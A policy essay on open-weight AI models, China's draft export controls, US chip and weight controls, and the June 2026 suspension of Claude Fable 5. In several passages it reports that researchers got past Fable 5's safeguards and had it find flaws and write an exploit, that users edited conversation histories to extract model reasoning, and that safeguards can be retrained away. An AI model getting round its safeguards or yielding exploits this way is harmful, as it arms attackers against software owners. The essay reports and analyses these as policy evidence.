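Many people who download a very large model cannot run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 18 chips, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip of the same kind. Nvidia lists its Blackwell data-centre chips as the supported hardware for Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers because of the computing power and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest open models.

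Renting lowers this barrier considerably. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack would cost about $46, which plenty of criminals could afford. But the hosting company controls the computers it rents out, so it can watch for misuse and close the account. This restores some of the supervision that publication removed, unless the attacker finds a less careful host.

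Retraining a large model to remove its safeguards takes more hardware and skill than using it. But only one person has to do it, because they can then publish the modified version for everyone else. Hardware therefore limits who can modify a model much more than who can obtain a modified one.

Smaller models weaken the barrier further. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for consumer graphics cards, people with only a home computer will probably be able to run a model as capable as Kimi K3 within about a year. That delay gives software owners useful extra time to fix their software, but preparing for a pandemic takes much longer.

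A model's size should therefore count in the decision to release it. Beam has 501 billion weights, less than a fifth of Kimi K3's, and Reflection AI says Beam needs three to four times less computing to run than many models of its class. Reflection concluded that Beam makes harmful activity no more accessible, but its biology tests compared what the models could do, not how many people could afford to run them. A smaller model that is slightly worse than one already public may add more danger than its test scores suggest.

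## Whether China will go on publishing its strongest models

The calculations so far assume that a rival will publish. In China, a handful of companies decide whether to publish, and the government could overrule any of them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They could judge a later model differently, and in 2026 they began to discuss limits. If China stopped publishing, L in the formula would become much longer and American restraint would regain much of its value.

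### Why the companies publish

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, said in an interview that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a developer could become famous by giving a model away, then earn money from hosted access and partnerships. Li added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because customers there "just don't accept your API", meaning access through the company's own servers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites the interview as evidence that companies would publish even if the state did not encourage them.

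A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish, because a customer who runs Kimi K3 on rented American hardware uses none of Moonshot's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He had reason to stress the shortage to investors, and the measured lags are far shorter, at two to ten months, but Chinese companies do have difficulty serving customers.

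Companies with large cloud businesses have more to lose by publishing. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute between Alibaba's technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about revenue from hosted access. Alibaba has since published a version of Qwen3.8-Max.

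These motives are strongest for a company that is behind and little known. A Chinese developer with the best model in the world would need less publicity and could charge more, so it might stop publishing its weights even without an order from Beijing.

### What the state gains

In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to offer development finance, and say it mainly offers access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt these models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. The download figures showed real adoption, but there is still little evidence that it brings political influence.

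Open weights also help China's chipmakers, who can tune their products to a published model. Liang thinks this is quickly eroding the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers use with its chips. But it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia, and China can't make enough of them. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices, which may appeal to officials who resent American limits on chip sales.

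Officials and legal scholars stress sovereignty. A ministry, bank or army that has the weights can run the model offline, train it on secret data and keep using it if the supplier cuts off service. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to have the weights but a weak reason to give them to everyone else, since a developer could deliver them privately to the army, the banks and Huawei. If Beijing ended worldwide publication, it would give up the foreign users, goodwill and free improvements by outside programmers that publication adds.

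### Reasons to stop

China cannot recall a published model either, and Chinese scholars say so openly. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, proposes a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. It would probably have included GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find such flaws.

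Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese targets the danger most likely to change Beijing's mind. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the capabilities of models such as Mythos worried Chinese officials and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. But a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. That argument leaves out criminals, who can rent enough computing power for a single attack quite cheaply.

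Webster doubts the common foreign expectation that the Communist Party will close its models for fear of dissidents. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, whether or not an AI model wrote the message, and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

Beijing also worries about losing technology to foreign companies. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion or more. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong (荣, 2026) considers the case an important cause of the export rules that followed. Those rules are therefore partly about who owns Chinese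 technology, which has little to do with misuse. Foreign rivals also get Chinese technology free when a model is published, as Harvey's use of Kimi K3 showed, but officials seem to mind that much less than a sale.

### From closed meetings to Xi Jinping's speech

The idea of sorting models into tiers became prominent in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

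- Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would file a notice with a regulator.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only in a limited way.

This was a scholar's suggestion, though some news reports presented it as more official than it was. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* distinguishes it from the government's talks, which began in June. The Commerce Ministry led those talks, and the state planning agency was also involved. The ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters revealed the meetings in early July. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can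 China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and ended his speech by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Some listeners nonetheless concluded that he had settled the matter in favour of publication.

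Webster reads the speech as evidence of a conflict the leadership has not resolved. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, and Mandarin generally uses one word for "safety" and "security". The phrase about open source predates today's language models and comes from a 2017 national AI plan. So Xi's praise of openness was real but fairly general, and he did not promise that every future model would be public. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech, a day ahead of schedule.

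The companies had some influence on the draft. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, that officials kept revising the AI entries over several months and accepted many of the companies' concerns (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 玉渊谭天, 2026). The lawyers did not list those concerns, but the draft leaves almost every way of selling Chinese AI abroad untouched, which suggests that lost foreign business was the main one.

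### The October draft

On October 16 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48 of 2026, 商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号). Of these, 23 are AI technologies, grouped into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in medicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but they can apply for a licence to export restricted ones.

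The prohibited AI items include technology for generating and mutating malicious code, models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The restricted items are broader. They include AI tools for finding software flaws, models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, and designs for advanced chips. Rong lists three thresholds for the core technology of large models, any one of which is enough:

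- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The draft sets separate thresholds for agents. For example, it restricts the technology behind a system that coordinates at least 60 agents at once, if the system also meets standards for speed and consistency.

For open weights, the exceptions matter more than the list. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The Commerce Ministry promises automatic licensing for new open releases, so a company can in most cases export as soon as it files, according to the ministry's answers in Jinrongjie's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (金融界, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as exporting it, unlike selling access through apps, websites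 or programming interfaces, though a company that uses its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence.

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they export anything on the list. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) also describes this interim duty. The form covers the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, which suits the sale of a patent much better than the release of a file anyone can download.

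Registration has not stopped publication. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although the model is well over the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. The public consultation closed on November 15.

### What a laboratory could still publish

The draft is quite lenient when applied to particular models. The first three rows below are based on Rong's reading, and the others on the ministry's stated rules.

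| Model | Why the draft would cover it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Exempt, because the weights are public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion parameters, but in the top ten | Exempt for the same reason |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed | More than 2 trillion parameters | Needs a licence to transfer, but not to sell access |
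| A future open model of Kimi K3's size | More than 2 trillion parameters | Automatic licence |
| A future open model good at finding software flaws | Restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Any model trained on core data | Prohibited technology | Its developer could not publish it |

The fifth row is the most important for this dispute. Z.ai could probably publish a successor to GLM-5.3 under these rules, because finding flaws is a restricted technology and open releases of restricted technology get simplified treatment. Officials could stop it by classifying a model that writes working exploits as technology for generating malicious code, which is prohibited. The boundary between the two categories is unclear, since the same model can usually find flaws and generate malicious code, and companies have asked for more detailed guidance.

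The draft is also milder than Chen's proposal. Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models, whereas the ministry would license their open release almost automatically. The licence would still give officials advance notice of a release and a legal opportunity to object without creating a new procedure. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open weights. That seems right about the powers Beijing is acquiring, but Beijing has so far let the releases continue.

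The thresholds for large models are based on size, effort and rank, which are poor guides to danger. A model with 500 billion parameters could rank outside the top ten and still be unusually good at planning a biological attack. *The Wire China* article warns that officials without reliable tests may set the threshold in the wrong place, and an open model that passes then spreads everywhere. The rank threshold also moves as other countries improve, and the ministry plans to drop technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. This suits a government protecting its lead, but a model doesn't become safer when rivals overtake it.

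### The official case for the draft

The Commerce Ministry says the revision targets no country and is routine, as China has updated the catalogue several times since 2001. It says controls on malicious code keep AI under human control and away from hostile groups, while easier licensing for open releases lets other countries share the benefits. It also promises extra help to members of the new Shanghai organisation.

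Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), emphasizes fairness more. Cui says that some countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue prevents foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best work. Cui adds that China is doing nothing unusual, since the United States, the European Union and Japan all control technology exports.

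Yuyuan Tantian argues that American policy has divided countries into friends and rivals, assuming that AI is safe only when a few hold it, whereas the Chinese draft applies the same technical standards to every buyer. It also argues that open weights spread the ability to govern AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so universities and governments anywhere can look for dangers in models they couldn't build themselves.

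The point about testing is a good one, since British and American evaluators could find out what GLM-5.2 could do without having to train it themselves. But nobody can recall a published model, so testing would be a much stronger reason to publish if outside testers received the weights first and officials acted on what they found. The automatic licence does not appear to require even the two weeks that Z.ai gave its security partners with GLM-5.3.

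The claim to treat all countries alike is also not entirely true, because members of the Shanghai organisation would get easier terms. Still, people in any country can download an open model, and American developers of closed models refuse to serve some countries.

### The reckoning from Beijing

If China stopped publishing its strongest models tomorrow, foreign users would not leave at once, because its existing models would remain available. They would start to leave when someone else published a better model, and an American company is the most likely to do that. Amazon's Ergo is already close behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

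An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let closing its models save China 4 units of harm a month until an American developer publishes an equal, and 1 unit a month afterwards, since attackers could then use the American model. Let it lose 1 unit of influence a month before that date and 6 a month after it, as users move to the American model. Over two years the results are:

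| Months until an American equal is public | Harm avoided | Influence lost | Value of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 114 | −72 |
| 15 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 24 | 96 | 24 | +72 |

China does better to keep publishing its strongest models unless American developers will take more than 15 months to publish equal ones. Each government therefore finds it harder to hold back while the other's companies publish. More American open models, which some people want as a way to win users from China, may thus give Beijing a stronger reason to keep publishing. American restraint would weaken that reason, but only if all the leading American developers took part.

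The result also depends on who suffers from the attacks. If criminals used Chinese open models mostly against American companies, the harm to China might be half as large, and the break-even point would rise to about 20 months. If someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on Chinese hospitals or power stations, the break-even point would fall, perhaps very quickly.

Beijing could let companies release general models but hold back those that are best at hacking, or ask them to delay releases by some months. Most foreign users want a cheap model for programming or writing, so China would keep nearly all of its influence. Moonshot has already moved a little in this direction by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. On present evidence, China will probably go on publishing strong general models for at least the next few releases. Any exceptions are most likely in cyberattack and biology,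 where American developers also have the best reasons to hold back.

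## What export controls and other national measures can change

A government can make restraint more useful without its rival's cooperation. It can control what its own companies send abroad, make it harder for the rival to build strong models, or discourage its own citizens from using the rival's models. These measures change different terms of the formula, and some do not change the danger from a published foreign model.

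| Measure | Main effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Licences for exporting closed weights | Protects L against theft |
| Cutting off foreign access to a hosted model | May raise d, but raises c a great deal |
| Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Lengthens L |
| Action against distillation | Lengthens L at little cost to ordinary customers |
| Bans or warnings aimed at businesses that use foreign models | Lowers c for domestic developers |
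| Identity checks by companies that rent out computing power | Raises s |
| Tests before release | Can make restraint compulsory at home, without changing L |

### Foreign availability in export law

During the Cold War, American companies barred from selling a machine to the Soviet bloc sometimes complained that a foreign competitor would sell an equivalent. Officials call this foreign availability. Restricting an item achieves little if buyers can get something just as good from another country.

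In 1988, Congress barred unilateral national-security controls except on items that had no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The current law, from 2018, is less strict. In the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls, Congress wrote only that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective" and that the government should limit them to specific security and foreign-policy interests.

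The Commerce Department agency that administers the controls still has a procedure for such cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau, known as BIS, asks four questions:

- Can the target country actually get the item?
- Is the supplier outside American jurisdiction?
- Is the supply large enough to make the control ineffective?
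- Is the foreign item of comparable quality?

For an open-weight Chinese model, the first three answers are clearly yes. Anyone can download it, its developer is in China, and one copy is enough because copying costs almost nothing. Only comparable quality is debatable. BIS compares function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, so if a control is meant to keep hacking ability from foreign armies, the comparison should depend on how well the foreign model hacks. By that standard, Kimi K3 was not comparable to Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026, despite its high general scores. GLM-5.3 was nearly comparable in August, at least for writing exploits.

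The procedure suits AI poorly in other ways. It gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a rival's release usually removes only part of the benefit of restraint. It is also slow. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide a company's claim, about as long as the measured lag in hacking, so the model might be obsolete by the time of the decision. The rules still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries, which suggests that nobody has thoroughly revised the rules since the early 1990s.

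If the Secretary finds foreign availability, BIS lifts the control unless the president decides that doing so would harm national security. A president who keeps the control must then negotiate with the supplier's government to end the availability. That requirement seems sensible, because a control on something buyers can get elsewhere works only if the other supplier cooperates.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

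A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in China's October 2026 draft. Companies would need a licence to send such weights to any country. BIS planned to refuse most applications because anyone who stole the weights once could copy them indefinitely, but it made an exception for 18 partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

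The rule did not limit access through apps or APIs, so American developers could have kept selling to foreign customers and c would have stayed low. It was meant to stop weights from leaking out of foreign data centres, which would have reduced L to almost nothing.

BIS exempted published weights from its export controls. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights, such as translation software and independent safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being.

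A further exemption covered any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that this let the threshold rise with the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free.

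Under this rule, a Chinese release could have loosened American controls automatically. BIS in effect set s to zero for every closed model no better than the best open one. That is reasonable when the model is general-purpose and the concern is a foreign spy. It is less reasonable for a specialised model, because BIS measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Kimi K3's strong general scores would have raised the threshold, and might have lifted controls on a closed model that was far better than K3 at hacking.

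*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the exemption for published weights left most open-source development outside the controls. An American company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could still have legally published them. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. A Chinese developer could avoid that claim by publishing its weights, so in theory the rule gave it a small extra reason to publish.

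Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline for most of it. The administration complained that the rule "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm Mayer Brown describes the government's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Whether the rule was rescinded or just not enforced, the United States had no working control on weights when it next wanted to restrict a model.

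### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government had already tried to control software that foreigners could also write. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, but the government exempted it from mandatory reviews of foreign availability. American companies therefore could not win a licence by showing that customers could buy an equivalent abroad.

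Those making the argument still prevailed in January 2000, when the government let companies export most encryption products after a technical review and let programmers post source code on the internet if they notified officials. Foreign competition, the growth of online commerce and lawsuits had made the old policy hard to defend.

The encryption case is a fairly good precedent for general-purpose models, since American companies were losing business without keeping the technology from anyone determined to have it. It is a weaker precedent for models that write exploits, because exploits can be used to break into hospitals, whereas encryption mostly protects its users and its spread mainly inconvenienced police and intelligence agencies.

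### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which was sold to the public, had stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice. It disabled both models for everyone by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

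Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia will get the item. The second ground fits badly because the letter covered foreigners everywhere, whatever they were doing. An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

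The lawyers' main question was whether letting a customer use a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the customer never receives the weights. BIS had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and companies had relied on this. The Commerce Department might reply that a customer who collects enough answers can distil the model. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing. With effort, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

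Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as the market's reply. But Z.ai gave the model only to paying subscribers on June 13 and didn't publish the weights until June 16, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Z.ai had already trained the model, so the order can have affected only the release date and the marketing.

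GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives scores from a benchmark of business documents: 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. If these follow the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63% of the time. The order did not affect Opus 4.8, so a customer who lost Fable 5 and cared mainly about quality could stay with Anthropic.

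On June 26 the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and to tell them sooner about any way around its safeguards.

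Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could also write the one exploit. So foreign availability existed for the specific behaviour that prompted the order, and h in the formula was close to zero. Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and wanted to redeploy its product. Officials may also have feared that the technique would expose the much stronger abilities behind the safeguards, although Anthropic found no sign of that.

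The order is therefore weak evidence about unilateral restraint in general. It did not withhold an ability that nobody else could supply, and it ended too soon to show whether followers slow down when they lose access to a leading model. It does show that officials could switch off a closed model like Fable 5 in an evening, which no government could have done to GLM-5.2 once its weights were public.

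It also suggests that taking a model away is more disruptive than never releasing it. The organisations that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had not yet built anything on Claude Mythos Preview, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a working product without warning. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over such models and no coherent rules for using it. Customers can plan much more easily for a rule they know in advance than for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening.

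### Whether restriction moves the danger elsewhere

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order taught foreign governments and companies that depending on American AI is a risk. Afterward, the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They also cite the growth of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have come before June, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Sakana's advertisement is at least some evidence of what customers were worried about, because it shows what the company thought would sell.

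Losing customers is a cost of restriction (c). More seriously, restriction may increase the harm itself by moving people from a monitored service to an open model that nobody monitors.

In the earlier example, a hundred attackers succeeded 10 times with a guarded service and 50 times with an equally able open model. If a government shuts down the service and more than 20 of the hundred switch to the open model, successful attacks become more common than before. If the open model is only half as able, more than 40 would have to switch for successful attacks to increase.

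In practice the effect is probably smaller. Skilled attackers would already be using the open model if it served them better, and casual ones rarely look for a substitute. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that its developer never offered to the public, because that model has no public users to drive elsewhere. It is a good reason not to close a well-guarded service suddenly, but it does little to justify publishing the model's weights.

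### Chips and chipmaking equipment

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials can count machines and check serial numbers but can't do the same with files. Khawam likewise thinks the controls can help if the government applies them at the right points (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Chips are the obvious place to apply them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years.

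Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who uses their machines. Exporters need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear buyers will pass them on. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

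The effect on L depends on how quickly better methods make up for missing chips. If controls divide a follower's computing power by k, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower loses about 12 × log k / log g months. The table uses the same two rates of improvement as the earlier estimate of China's disadvantage.

| Share of computing the follower loses | Extra months if needs fall by two-thirds a year | Extra months if needs fall by nine-tenths a year |
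|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Half | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Three-quarters | 15.1 | 7.2 |

In the worked example, each additional month of lag added 9 units to the value of restraint. Controls that halved the follower's computing would add at least 32 units, enough to raise that value at a one-month lag from −15 to about +17. These figures are probably too high, since the same method overestimated China's present lag.

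The gap in ability might have closed altogether without export controls, so the fact that it narrowed as they tightened, which critics point out, doesn't show they failed. A better objection is that China is learning to do without American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* says Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that when Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, to protect demand for Chinese chips. If so, the controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than the ban on finished chips, since they limit how many good chips Huawei can get.

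Controls on chips also work against restraint, because a chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to publish their models. The controls may therefore delay each Chinese model but make it more likely to be released with open weights. They probably still help on balance, because the delay gives defenders time and Chinese companies have other strong reasons to publish anyway. An article at Just Security similarly concludes that controls can provide time but don't determine who leads.

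### Action against distillation

Blocking distillation would lengthen the lag without requiring a developer to withhold anything from honest customers. However, no block would be complete, and nobody knows how much trailing developers depend on American models.

So far companies have done more than the government. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two measures that Anthropic introduced in October. It stopped customers from editing the history of a conversation, which some had apparently done to extract the model's reasoning, and it separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. Such measures are a small burden compared with withdrawing a model, though the first inconveniences some legitimate developers who edit histories for ordinary reasons.

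The US government's main threat is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American technology without a licence. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the government looked certain in July to add some Chinese companies to the list. By mid-October it had not added any over distillation.

Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing would have a limited effect. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Z.ai went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder to buy chips and legal access to American services, but a company that distils through fraudulent accounts doesn't rely on legal access. A listing may be a stronger deterrent to a company with a large international business to lose, such as Alibaba.

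The Entity List governs what people send to a listed company, not what they download from it. American evaluators and security firms tested GLM-5.2 freely although its developer was on the list. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it describes one as a way to block American access to a company's models.

### Rules against using Chinese models

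US officials have considered ways to keep American companies away from Chinese models, including a ban, limits on government purchasing and security warnings, but they have not imposed a general ban. In November they were discussing a milder option, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use a Chinese model, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The example was Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing.

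None of these measures would do much about attackers. Airbnb would obey a ban because it has lawyers, auditors and customers who would notice if it didn't. A criminal who plans to extort a hospital is already prepared to commit a much worse offence than using a forbidden model. They can download the weights from a foreign website or get them from a friend, and run them in secret. Many attackers also live outside the United States, where an American ban doesn't apply. These measures therefore leave h and L in the formula unchanged.

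A ban could make defence harder. Hugging Face relied on open models after the July attack on its systems. A security team that obeyed a ban would have fewer models to choose from than the attackers it was investigating.

A ban does change c. If American companies may not use Kimi K3, an American developer that withholds its own weights loses fewer customers at home, but it still loses them elsewhere. Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen, as does a leading model from the United Arab Emirates. American businesses would bear much of the ban's expense through higher prices.

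Limits on government purchasing have a better justification, though it has little to do with restraint. An agency that handles secrets has reason to avoid a model that is easy to hijack or writes insecure code, and it can do so without forbidding anyone else to use the model.

Measures aimed at companies that rent out computing power are more promising, because most criminals would need these companies to run the largest open models. If the companies checked their customers' identities and watched for attacks, a published model would be harder to misuse, s would rise, and withholding a comparable model would be more worthwhile. The November rule already requires some foreign data centres to identify their users, although its aim is to stop Chinese companies from training models. Extending these checks to people who run open models would raise privacy concerns, and the checks would not work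 for models small enough to run at home.

### Testing before release

The federal government asks developers to submit models before release but does not generally require it. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a voluntary 30-day review of models' hacking ability under an executive order of June 2. They also list a California frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027. The voluntary system can still affect releases. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown, a second developer released new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Graylin and Rosenwasser identify the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

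A compulsory test, such as the one in the law Amodei proposed in November, would apply to every American developer and so remove some of the competitive pressure between them. It would do much less about a model from Beijing, because an American regulator can't stop Moonshot from putting the weights on a Chinese server. The regulator could forbid American companies to host or sell untested models, which would keep such models off Hugging Face and the main cloud platforms. That would probably deter casual users, who tend to take whatever is easiest to find, but it would delay a skilled attacker by perhaps an hour.

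Other powers face the same limit. Since August, the European Union has been able to enforce rules that require companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, including foreign companies, to test those models and report incidents. The EU can fine a developer or bar it from the European market, but it can't recall published weights. China requires a security assessment before a company offers an AI service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, but the requirement didn't prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

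A government that can't stop the release of a foreign model may still be able to test it beforehand. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its announcement and the release of its weights. That is enough time to warn the owners of vulnerable software, but they can seldom fix much of it before the release.

### Free-speech limits

American export rules exempt information that is already published, and *Harvard Law Review* connects this exemption with the constitutional protection of speech. The Berman Amendment similarly bars the president from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials". The company that sued over the June order argued that Fable 5 and its answers are such materials.

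Courts have not settled whether weights are speech. The closest precedents again concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that a mathematician's source code was protected expression and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads trillions of weights, so a court might decide that a model is more like a machine than an essay.

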